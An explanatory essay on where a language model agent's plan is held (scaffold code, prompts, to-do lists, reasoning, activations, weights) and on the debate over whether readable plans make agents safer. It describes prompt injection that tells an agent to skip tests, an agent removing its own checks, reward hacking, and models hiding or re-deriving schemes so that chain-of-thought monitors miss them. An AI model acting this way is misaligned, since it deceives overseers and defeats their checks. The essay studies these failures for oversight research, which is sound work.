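# Where the plan sits in a language model agent, and what that means for oversight

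## What a language model agent is and where it can hold a plan

A language model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing software or finding and ordering something on the web. The language model is a neural network that, by itself, can only continue text. An ordinary program called the scaffold (some developers say "harness") gives the model instructions, tools and some form of memory, and runs it repeatedly until the task ends. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and repair software, are examples.

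Tasks with many steps usually call for a plan, which an agent can hold in several places. A programmer may have fixed it in the scaffold. The model may write it out before acting, save it in a file or send it to another agent. The plan may also form inside the network and never appear as text. Its location matters for oversight because a person can open a file and read it, but the inside of a neural network consists of numbers that are hard to interpret. Location also matters because a plan that a program enforces limits the agent in a way that a written suggestion does not. Researchers disagree about where the plan that matters sits in present agents and where it should sit.

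### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex works from one step to the next. Other agents differ in detail but follow much the same cycle.

1. The scaffold builds the context, which is all the text the model receives at one call. For Codex this includes general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and, last, the user's request.
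2. The model computes and writes. Its output is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "write this file".
3. The scaffold carries out the tool call. The model never touches the computer directly.
4. The scaffold adds the call and its result to the end of the context and returns to step 2.

One request from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the context has to grow with each of them because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* calls language models "stateless" and treats memory as something the surrounding agent has to provide. So if an agent at its thirteenth step is still following a plan it had at its twelfth, either the plan is in the context, or it is stored somewhere outside that the scaffold or the model consults, or the network works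 it out again from the same text.

Every model has a maximum length of text it can process at once, which limits the context. When a Codex session exceeds a set number of tokens (the units of text a model processes), the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter list of items. According to Bolin, one of these items is encrypted and preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the earlier conversation. A plan from early in a long session may therefore survive in a form the user cannot read.

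An unwritten plan would have to form in step 2. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it runs a forward pass, in which numbers representing the text move through a stack of layers and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass.

A forward pass uses two sets of numbers, the weights and the activations. Training sets the weights, often many billions of them, and they stay the same in every run until someone retrains the model. The network computes the activations as it processes an input. Later passes can draw on the activations at earlier positions in the text, so a result the network reaches at the end of a question can affect a word twenty tokens later without being written out. A new call can recover these activations, because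 the same text and weights produce the same activations, and providers often store part of the earlier computation and reuse it to save money.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. Within the loop this is just more text, but not everyone can see it. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt at the next call. An agent's trajectory is the full record of a run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results. It is the main material for a monitor, a person or another model that reads what an agent writes and does to detect misbehaviour.

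### ReAct and planner-executor designs

Most agents descend from the design in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which lets a model alternate between reasoning and acting. At time t the agent has the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation from the environment and each a is an action. A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each next action. ReAct enlarges the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of everything one can write in language. An item from L, called a "thought", changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context, so that cₜ₊₁ is cₜ followed by the thought.

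A plan in a ReAct thought therefore has an effect only because it stays in the context, where the model processes it later. Thoughts may split a goal into parts, track progress or revise the plan after something unexpected happens, and the design does not separate thoughts that contain plans from those that contain facts or guesses. For question answering, Yao and colleagues had the model write a thought before every action. In longer tasks with many small actions, the model wrote thoughts only occasionally, at points it selected.

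Planner-executor designs keep the plan separate from the actions that carry it out. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) describes a system for web tasks in which one model, the planner, writes the plan and another, the executor, carries it out. If a user asks it to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the planner writes two steps: go to the list of contributors, then identify and follow the top one. The executor turns each step into clicks on the page. The first plan cannot include the contributor's name because the executor has not opened the list yet. The system therefore lets the planner write a new plan after each action, which can include the name once the page has shown it.

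How often the planner runs is a design choice. In the main setup of *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), it runs once, working from the task and a picture of the first web page, and the executor then has up to 30 actions to finish. The comparison agent is a single model that writes a new plan at every step along with its next action. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends a stricter design for security, in which the planner must write its plan in a fixed format and a verifier, which can sit between planner and executor, inspects the plan before anything runs.

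Agents that write plans differ in how much the plan controls what they do. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements that use the same model and the same possible actions. The first is plain ReAct. In the second, the model writes a plan and the scaffold pastes it into the context of the same ReAct loop, where the model can follow it or drift from it. In the third, the model names one of four kinds of planning, and a fixed rule uses that choice to select the program that runs the task. If the model names "hierarchical", for instance, the selected program has a component that hands out subgoals to workers and collects their results.

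### Explicit, implicit and latent planning

For oversight purposes, a plan is a representation of future steps or outcomes that helps determine what the agent does now. A to-do list that has no effect on any later step is not a plan, and neither is an account of the steps that the model writes after it has finished. A tendency that affects behaviour but represents nothing about the future is not a plan either.

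Explicit planning leaves a separate record of steps, in text, code or a data structure, that later steps use. Implicit planning shapes behaviour without leaving such a record. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) makes almost the same distinction, but bases it on where the plan is represented in relation to the network. It calls planning explicit if the representations are outputs of the model and implicit if they are part of its hidden activations. The first definition is wider and more useful for agents, because it counts a plan written in a scaffold's code as explicit even if no model produced it.

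Maar and colleagues also split planning into two stages. In forward planning, the network forms a representation at an early position of something due later in the text. In backward planning, it uses that representation to produce the words in between. Suppose a question asks which animal has a trunk, and the answer is "It is an elephant". The model has to write "an" before "elephant". If the network already represents the elephant at the question mark, and that representation leads it to write "an" instead of "a", both stages have taken place. Implicit planning is called latent planning when an internal representation causes a later output and also shapes what comes before it.

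The literature does not use these terms consistently. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026), a study of coding agents, uses "implicit planning" to mean the conventions that a scaffold imposes turn by turn, such as how finely it divides the work, when the agent moves from exploring to editing and what happens after a failure. These conventions can shape every action without anything representing a future step, so they are not implicit planning as defined above. Oota and colleagues describe plain ReAct as an implicit-planning baseline, although a ReAct thought may well contain a written plan.

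A habit is hard to tell apart from an unwritten plan. For example, a coding agent may always run the tests after changing a program. The network may represent the coming test while it writes the change, and write the change so that the test will be easy to run. Or it may represent nothing about testing at that stage, and a finished edit in the context makes a test command the most probable next output. The agent's actions can be identical in both cases. Even an edit that suits the later test remarkably well is weak evidence of a plan, because training may have taught the model to write edits in that style. To separate the two, researchers have to change the suspected representation inside the network and check whether both the later output and the steps before it change.

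If an agent has a plan, an overseer could in principle find out about a later step before the agent takes it. A habit contains no forecast of later steps, so the overseer can only predict the behaviour from how the agent acted in similar situations.

### One bug fix in seven places

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February and tells a coding agent to fix it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which several coding scaffolds recommend to their models. The agent navigates to the code that probably contains the bug, reproduces the bug with a failing test, patches the code, and validates the patch by running tests. This four-step plan can exist in at least seven forms.

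**Scaffold code.** *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built to work without an autonomous agent, in which an ordinary program sets the order of work. The program shows the model a tree of the project's files and prompts it to pick out the suspicious ones, then narrows the search to functions and finally to lines. Next, it prompts the model for several candidate patches. In the last phase, it prompts the model for tests that reproduce the bug, runs them, and uses the results to pick a patch. The model responds to each prompt but never selects the next step.

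The **system prompt** is the standing text that a developer places at the start of the context. Here the four steps appear as instructions: find the code, write a failing test, fix the fault, and run the tests. Liu and colleagues call a plan in this position "advisory" because the scaffold does not check whether the agent follows it. How closely agents follow such a plan has to be measured.

**To-do list in the context.** Codex gives the model a tool named `update_plan`, and a call to it becomes part of the context like any other tool call. Anthropic's *Todo tracking* explains that the agent in Claude Code adds each item as pending, marks it as in progress and then as completed, and deletes items it no longer needs. For the calendar bug, the list might read "find leap-year check, write failing test, fix, run test suite", with the first item marked as completed.

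**Chain of thought.** The model may write that the crash probably comes from the leap-year check, that a test with the date 29 February would confirm this, and that it can then fix the bug. These sentences are a plan if the model uses them in later steps. A reader has to pick them out from guesses, calculations and abandoned ideas.

**File or message.** The agent can save the four steps in a file in the project folder, where a later session will find them. If several agents share the work, one may write to another: "Reproduce the crash on 29 February and send me the failing test." The second agent then has one step of the plan in its context and may have no information about the others.

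**Activations.** In the example, latent planning would mean that a pattern of activations inside the network represents the coming test and influences the patch as the agent writes it, before any text has mentioned a test.

**Weights.** A model trained on thousands of successful repairs may go through the four steps without instruction. Developers sometimes aim for this. Thangarajah and colleagues train models on trajectories that contain a planning phase, so that planning becomes an ability of the model rather than a fixed feature of one scaffold. The weights store a general procedure and nothing about this particular calendar. In a given run, that procedure may appear as a written list, a pattern of activations or plain habit.

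| Place | Form of the four-step plan | How long it lasts | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold code | A program that runs the steps in order | Until someone changes the program | Its developers, and the public if the code is open |
| System prompt | Instructions at the start of the context | Every call, in every run that uses the same prompt | The developer and the model; users only if the developer shows it |
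| To-do list in context | Short items, often with a status | The run, unless the agent deletes items or the scaffold shortens the context | The agent, the scaffold and usually the user |
| Chain of thought | Sentences among other reasoning | As long as the scaffold keeps the reasoning in the context | The model's provider; a Codex user gets a summary |
| File or message | A document, or a request to another agent | Until someone deletes it, possibly long after the run | Anyone who can open the folder or the channel, including other agents |
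| Activations | A pattern of numbers inside the network | As long as the text that gave rise to it stays in the context | Whoever runs the network and has tools to interpret it |
| Weights | A learned tendency to take the four steps | Until someone retrains the model | The developer, and the public if the weights are open |

An agent often holds its plan in several of these places at once, and the versions may differ. The system prompt for the calendar repair may require a failing test before any edit, while the to-do list omits the test and training has inclined the agent to patch early. Reading only the most accessible version is not enough to establish which one governs the agent's behaviour.

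### Inspectable, editable, binding

Three properties of a plan bear on oversight, and a plan can have any of them without the others.

A plan is inspectable if an overseer can access and understand it. The company that runs a model can record every activation, but access to these recordings alone doesn't let it understand the plan. When reasoning is encrypted, the user might be able to understand the text but cannot access it. Whether a plan is inspectable therefore depends on the overseer, and the answer may differ between OpenAI, a business that uses Codex and an outside auditor, even for the same run.

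A plan is editable if changing it changes the agent's behaviour in the intended way. Yao and colleagues describe a person correcting an agent mid-task by rewriting one of its thoughts. Editing a written plan also tests whether the plan affects what the agent does. If someone deletes "run test suite" from the list for the calendar bug and the agent runs the tests anyway, something other than the list caused that step, perhaps the system prompt, a latent plan or a habit from training.

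A plan is binding if something other than the model prevents the agent from acting outside it. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) shows how the same plan can constrain an agent weakly or strongly. It stores procedures as a graph in which each node is a goal and each link marks what has to come first. At the weak end, the scaffold adds the relevant part of the graph to the prompt as text. At the strong end, it checks every action the model proposes against the graph and rejects any that comes too early. For the calendar bug, such a check could block all edits to the program until a test has failed.

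Such a gate constrains the agent only in what it checks, so it can require a failing test before the patch but does not determine what the patch contains. *Agentless* has the same limit, since its program sets when the model writes a patch and the model still determines what to write. Within each step, the model may follow a smaller plan of its own, which may be in its chain of thought or its activations even though the larger plan is in code.

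People and programs other than the overseer can also make edits. An attacker could add a line to the bug report saying that the tests are out of date and that the agent should skip them. This is called prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as instructions. An attacker could do something similar through files or messages between agents. The agent itself can also drop an item from its to-do list and, if it has permission to change the scaffold's files, remove the check that made the plan binding. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) rates such changes to an agent's own procedures as much riskier than additions to its store of facts or past experiences, because the changes can introduce bugs or subvert what the agent's designers intended.

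## The view that plans written in plain language make agents safer

Several researchers argued in 2023 that a language model agent keeps most of its plan in text, and that this makes it safer than other powerful AI systems are likely to be. Programmers had just begun running GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in loops that let it pursue a goal over many steps. The researchers usually compared these agents with a single large network trained end to end to bring about some outcome, with every intermediate step hidden in its activations.

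### Parts and interfaces that people understand

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, argued that these agents consist of parts that each solve a task people understand, joined by interfaces people understand. In the calendar repair, one call to the model might name the suspicious file, another might write the failing test and a third might write the patch. The calls pass these outputs to one another, and a programmer can check each one.

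Christiano expected an agent with this structure to take steps that a person would rate highly given the goal, because the model's guess about what people would do shapes each step. He thought even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people would find unacceptable. Nobody has to turn the goal into a measurable score, so there is no score for the agent to cheat on.

Christiano also expected developers to need less powerful models, because good scaffolding lets an agent reach a given level of ability with a weaker network. He tied the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while concealing other aims, to the complexity of whatever developers optimise end to end. That risk should fall if human-designed interfaces handle more of the agent's task.

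This comparison holds ability fixed, but Christiano had reservations about speeding up the development of agents. Better agents attract investment in AI generally, which leaves less time to prepare. However, neglecting agents while spending billions on larger models could create an "overhang", a stock of cheap improvements that someone later makes all at once. He guessed that gaining a day of AI progress through better agents in 2023 would slow later progress by about half a day, and that a day of preparation once AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023. On those figures, the gain and the loss cancel out. Counting the safety benefits too, he tentatively guessed that better agent design was good on balance, but he strongly discouraged people from accelerating agents as a way to improve safety. His argument covered only better scaffolding, not better methods for training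 agents end to end.

Two related proposals from the same year concern how to use the readable structure. One dealt with systems like AutoGPT, an early program that ran GPT-4 in a loop with memory and tools. Such a system needs many calls to pursue an objective in the world, because it has to act, observe the result and adjust. Information about the objective must pass from each call to the next, so an overseer who monitors every channel should be able to find it. The proposal identified two ways this could fail. Training the whole system for performance might compress the text passed between calls until people cannot follow it, or a deceptive model might disguise its objective. Disguise is harder than it seems, because the text has to make the next call pursue the same hidden objective without alerting the overseer.

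The other proposal was Eric Drexler's role architecture, which divides a large task among models with separate roles. Some models propose plans and others evaluate them. People choose a plan, and other models carry it out in small steps that people can review. Each model does a short task, with limits on its inputs and actions, and then stops. Writing a long-term plan can be one of these short tasks, so the model that writes the plan doesn't have to keep running to pursue it. Drexler wanted the system to tolerate errors from models that usually, but not always, do what people want.

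### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument

The most detailed version comes from the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They ask how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe because it loses control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they set aside catastrophes that people cause on purpose. Their argument has five premises:

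1. The probability of such a catastrophe is proportional to the difficulty of aligning AGI, which for them means giving it an acceptably low probability of seeking power.
2. Three problems account for much of that difficulty: reward misspecification, goal misgeneralization and uninterpretability.
3. A language agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as readable sentences, and its architecture fixes the role each sentence plays in producing action.
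4. Storing them this way reduces or removes all three problems.
5. If AGI is possible at all, developers can build it as a language agent, and they will probably want to, because such agents are capable, easy to instruct and easy to explain.

The third premise describes a design like that of Smallville, a simulated town in which every resident is a language model agent with a written backstory. The scaffold records each resident's observations as sentences in a memory file. The model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The plan goes into the same file and guides what the resident does, but the model can revise it in response to events. One resident, Sam Moore, started a day with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances. The argument requires only that Sam behave as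 though he had beliefs and desires, whether or not he really has them.

### The three problems

Reward misspecification occurs when the score that training optimises fails to capture what the designers want. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent learned to turn the red brick upside down. In another, an agent playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that one can instead tell a language agent "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", because the model has enough common sense to distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

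Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right. The system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Researchers trained agents to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When the agents were then given many keys and few chests, they kept collecting keys as if keys were valuable in themselves. A language agent that knows keys are only a means to open chests should stop when it has enough. Language can also distinguish features that always occur together in training. If every line an agent has followed was both yellow and diagonal, its training doesn't show whether colour or shape matters, but a written instruction can specify which.

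A system is uninterpretable when people cannot explain in human terms why it produces its outputs. Neural networks are hard to interpret because they have vast numbers of parameters, and a single neuron may store information about both dogs and cars. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network inside a language agent is just as opaque. They compare it to the neurons of a human planner, whom others can understand through beliefs and desires without examining the brain. On their view, people could inspect the agent's plan even though they cannot interpret the network that produced it.

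The argument is stronger for the agent's task than for the model that interprets the task, because developers still train that model on scores. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves report that models trained on human approval tend to tailor their answers to what they expect the user to think. They also report that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, explained how to steal without getting caught, apparently because it had learned to be helpful regardless of harm. Writing the goal of the Lego task in English avoids a badly designed score, but the model that interprets the English may have learned the wrong lesson from its own training.

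The appeal to common sense also depends on models acting on what they know. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) tested this for dangerous actions. Models gave the right answer more than 98% of the time when asked directly whether an action, such as running a command that erases a computer's files, was dangerous. Their performance fell by more than 23% when they had to spot the same kinds of risk in the record of an actual run. When they acted as agents, they passed fewer than 26% of the safety tests. More capable models and models trained to reason showed the same pattern. An agent may therefore know that a step is a bad way to reach its goal and take it anyway.

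### How far the estimate of risk should fall

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the rise of language agents should lower a reasonable person's estimate of the risk by about a factor of ten. They start from four probabilities that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Each assumes that AGI arrives and that the propositions before it in his list are true, and together they multiply to a risk of about 10% if AGI arrives. In the more cautious of their two numerical examples, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut two of these probabilities by half and one by a quarter.

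| Proposition | Carlsmith | Cut | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that rarely seeks power is much harder to build than equally able AGI without that property | 0.40 | one half | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | one quarter | 0.49 |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | one half | 0.20 |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | none | 0.95 |
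| All four | 0.099 | | 0.019 |

The risk falls from about 10% to 1.9%, a factor of about five. The two philosophers' bolder example uses cuts of 90%, 50% and 90%, which bring the risk down to 0.05%, a factor of 200. The headline figure of ten lies between these two factors. If the middle cut stays at a quarter, a tenfold fall requires the other two cuts to be about 63% each. No measurement supports 63% over 50% or 90%, and the philosophers say they find precise probabilities hard to assign. The factor of ten is therefore a judgement, and the arithmetic only illustrates it.

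All three cuts also share an assumption, that the stored text governs what the agent does. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that it does not in the AGI systems people actually build, and that Carlsmith's 10% stands in that case. The overall risk is then a quarter of 9.9% plus three quarters of 1.9%, or about 3.9%, a fall by a factor of 2.5. Even if the risk were zero whenever the assumption held, the fall could not exceed a factor of four. A tenfold fall therefore requires at least 90% confidence that the text governs the action. Cutting each probability separately also treats the cuts as independent. If language agents did turn out to be hard to align and did start seeking power, that would be evidence that their stored text was a poor guide to their actions. The cut to the third probability, which relies on people reading the text and stopping the agent in time, should therefore be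 smaller.

### Text that plays a role other than its plain meaning

One early critic objected to the claim that the architecture fixes the role of the text. A programmer could wrap an agent's task list in a function that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it when the agent reads the list. The file would contain "Do not write a poem about existential risk" while the agent wrote the poem. The critic concluded that English words in a file need not mean what they appear to mean.

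The two philosophers replied that they had never claimed all agents use text in the same way. They argued that someone who knows any given agent's architecture can work out how to translate its stored sentences into the roles they play. In the critic's example, the translation is to reverse every task, which makes the file readable again.

This answer works when the translation is in the scaffold's code, where a programmer can find it. It works less well if the model has learned to use words in an unusual way, because the translation is then in the weights. The compressed messages that worried the advocates of monitoring AutoGPT would be an example. The scaffold might pass a sentence unchanged from one call to the next, and an overseer who read it might still not know what the second call would do with it.

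### Whether readable agents can compete

The safety benefits matter little if developers prefer another design. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that depend on know-how or experimentation, and that investment would then shift to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. They suggest keeping the readable planner and adding modules trained by reinforcement learning for narrow skills. Some critics doubted in 2023 that dividing a task among many calls to a model improved results, since AutoGPT worked poorly. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, was evidence against this view, because it performed worse when its developers removed parts of its scaffold.

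Agents such as Codex and Claude Code have since shown that a language model in a loop can compete. Their success does not show whether the planning stays in the text, and critics of Christiano expected training on whole tasks to move it into the network. Goldstein has become more cautious on a related point. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, attribute the human-like goals of language models to their training on human text. Newer reasoning models go through a second phase of training, which trains them to reach correct answers through long chains of reasoning in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, which mastered board games with strategies that people found strange. Salib and Goldstein warn that human-like goals may drift in such models, and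 that the common sense on which the 2023 argument relied could drift with them.

### An unsafe model inside a readable agent

The model might also have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent whose underlying model, a future "GPT-10", writes a Valentine's Day party plan that secretly serves the model's own goals. They consider this unlikely for three reasons. Nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead. The model's weights do not change while the agent runs, so it cannot learn a long-term scheme during that time. It would have to store any such scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

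The first reason does not hold for current agents. The tool list and permission rules in Codex's context leave little doubt about what the model's outputs do. The second reason still holds for an ordinary run, but the third does not always hold. The user cannot read the encrypted item that Codex carries forward from a long session. A model also may not need to store the scheme. If similar text leads it to the same scheme each time, it can work the scheme out again at every call, and the memory file will contain only the party plan.

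Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also propose safeguards that do not depend on the model's ignorance. A weaker and better-understood model such as GPT-4 could grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and the scaffold could block any plan that failed. Or the agent could act only when ten copies of the model recommended the same plan. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* gives some support to the first idea. It found that models judged risk better in general terms than in the middle of a task, so it introduced a verifier that works from an abstract description of what the agent is about to do. This gap weakens the appeal to common sense, but it is also a reason to have a separate model read the plan.

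Biased prompts are a further worry, because earlier research had found that models could produce reasoning to support an answer hinted at in the prompt without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and report that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reply is hard to accept for an agent that reads bug reports and web pages, since the people who write them may want the agent to act in a particular way, or may be attackers.

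They do not recommend making agents more capable, and they accept that it may be safer to build no agents at all. But they argue that if money is going into agents, it should go into language agents first. Goldstein also expects less from oversight in his later work. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that arbitrarily powerful AI would require arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make them.

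### Easier alignment and easier misuse

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that language agents are easier to align but thinks the damage from harmful ones will probably outweigh the benefits. Yum expects more harmful systems to appear because terrorists, criminals and hostile states can also give an agent any goal in plain English. Some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, are irreversible, and malicious users face none of the approval processes that slow down a medical product. Readable plans could make matters worse, because a group that hesitates to use AI for a bioweapon for fear of errors might be reassured if it could check the agent's thinking.

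In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that adopting language agents should be judged by how much it changes the probability of each outcome compared with ordinary AI progress. Surveillance systems and better cancer detection will arrive whether or not anyone adopts language agents, so they should not count for or against the strategy. Yum's list of bad outcomes also omits a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which language agents are supposed to make less likely. Yum does argue that the failures of misaligned systems are often harmless, such as a clumsy translation. Kirk-Giannini answers that the concern is about advanced agents that competently pursue unintended goals.

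The reply shows that Yum has not established a net harm, but it does not establish a net benefit either. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) treat the conflict as a trade-off that varies with context. They argue that alignment need not increase misuse in principle, but that many current alignment techniques plausibly do. Whether readable plans help a criminal depends largely on who can read them. If he runs the whole agent on his own computer, he can use the plans to check it. If he rents the agent from a company that monitors its agents' plans, they can expose him.

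### What the view needs to be true

The view depends on the text guiding the action, so people must be able to edit the plan as well as inspect it. A scaffold can guarantee that a sentence reaches the model, but it takes experiments to find out how the model uses it.

The view also depends on little of the important planning happening outside the text. The network can fairly safely work out small steps, such as how to spell a variable, without writing them down. But a harmful plan may also be small. Every line of the to-do list for the calendar bug could be accurate while the patch contained a deliberate security flaw that the list didn't mention. An overseer therefore learns less from the text if the model can plan more between written steps.

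Finally, someone has to read the text and be able to act on it. Few users will follow hundreds of tool calls, so the reader will often be another model. That reader needs access to the full record, including any reasoning the provider encrypts, and enough time and authority to stop the agent before a harmful step takes effect.

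## The view that training moves planning into the network

A monitor can read a plan only if the agent writes it down. One critic of Christiano predicted in 2023 that training would lead agents to write down less and less of their planning, partly because developers already rewarded chat models for short answers, which favours solving a problem internally over writing out its parts. The critic also expected developers to train agents end to end on long, game-like tasks, so that the score for the whole task would shape everything the agent did. These agents would still be language models in a loop, but their planning would no longer have to happen in steps a person could follow.

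### How rewards can favour unwritten plans

Penalising long outputs discourages written plans. Suppose developers give a reward of 1 for success and subtract a small penalty λ for every token. If the model writes a plan, it succeeds with probability p₁ and uses n₁ tokens. If it plans internally, it succeeds with probability p₂ and uses n₂ tokens. Training favours the unwritten plan whenever λ(n₁ − n₂) > p₁ − p₂. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, writing a 500-token plan reduces the reward by 0.05, so training favours writing it only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. Written plans should disappear first on easy tasks, where they do little to improve a capable model's chance of success.

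A reward based only on results does not penalise a model for writing out its reasoning. It encourages such writing wherever it helps, but gives the model no reason to keep the text readable. This training has produced models that write a great deal. DeepSeek-R1, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, learned to notice and correct mistakes in its written reasoning.

Christiano had expected something similar. He accepted that for questions of any fixed difficulty, written reasoning would become a worse guide to how the model reached its answer, because better models could answer at once. But he offered to bet that the gap between a model's snap judgements and its performance with written reasoning would widen, and he thought end-to-end training would add little. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about the hardest tasks an agent can do, where Christiano expected models to keep relying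 on written reasoning.

### Learned optimization

The critic's worry arises because training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well, but does not dictate how the network produces them. The network may end up with a large collection of habits, or with a procedure that represents possible actions, predicts their consequences and selects the action that best serves some goal. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues called the second possibility learned optimization, or mesa-optimization.

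Training might favour such a procedure because habits cover only a limited number of situations. Chess and similar games have far too many positions for a network to learn a response to each one, but a search can work out an answer for the current position.

A learned search needs a standard for ranking outcomes, and goal misgeneralization can make that standard wrong. A coding agent rewarded when tests pass might learn to rank outcomes by whether the tests pass rather than whether the bug is gone. Searching makes this error more dangerous because the agent can find new and effective ways to reach the wrong goal, even in unfamiliar surroundings where an agent acting on a bad habit would tend to fail.

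An agent may deceive its developers if its search accounts for how they would react. They would retrain an agent whose goal they disliked, so the search may rank hiding the goal above revealing it. If the network can carry out this search without writing it out, the chain of thought for the calendar repair may cover only leap years, and a monitor reading it would find no evidence of the plan. The monitor can still inspect the patch, but it then has to recognise the harm from the action alone, possibly after the damage is done.

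This argument needs evidence that networks learn to plan without writing the plan down, that the planning serves an unintended goal, and that the plan includes concealment. Game-playing networks provide evidence only for the first claim.

### Sokoban agents that plan without a search procedure

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. A careless push can make the level unsolvable, so the player has to think ahead. Programs for such games often combine a model of the rules with a procedure that searches through possible moves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues gave their network neither. Before each move, the network passes an image of the level through its three layers three times. They trained it on rewards alone: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target,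 and small deductions for each step and for pushing a box off its target.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of levels it had not been trained on. A rival design with a built-in mechanism for simulating future moves solved 84%. Guez and colleagues also made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it more computation but no new information, and it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the training and found that the benefit of extra time appeared within 70 million training steps. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network could by then solve those without the extra time.

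Good use of thinking time suggests planning, but elaborate habits might produce the same behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the activations of an agent with the same design. They guessed that it would represent two facts about every square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

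Linear probes predict these values from the agent's activations. For each value k, a probe computes a score wₖ · g, where g is the list of 32 activations at a square and wₖ is a list of 32 numbers fitted to past games. The probe then predicts the value with the highest score. These probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than probes that received only the board.

The readings formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The agent appeared to extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and it sometimes replaced an infeasible route with a longer one that worked. The readings became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps.

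They then edited the plan by adding a probe's numbers to the agent's activations, so that g became g + wₖ. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the numbers for "never" to squares on the short route and those for a direction to the start of the long route. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Random numbers of similar size had this effect in 28% to 34% of cases. Sending a box along the long route succeeded less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random numbers.

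Researchers can therefore inspect and edit an unwritten plan, at least if they have the weights and guess correctly what the network represents. A Sokoban level has few candidates, but the possible contents of a software agent's plan are much harder to list in advance.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The clearest evidence from chess concerns Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine that normally combines a network with a separate program that searches through moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program, so it had to choose each move in a single forward pass. The network is a transformer, like most language models, and it processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes tokens.

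Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. A probe predicted White's second move in such puzzles from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. Probes on a network with random weights reached 15%.

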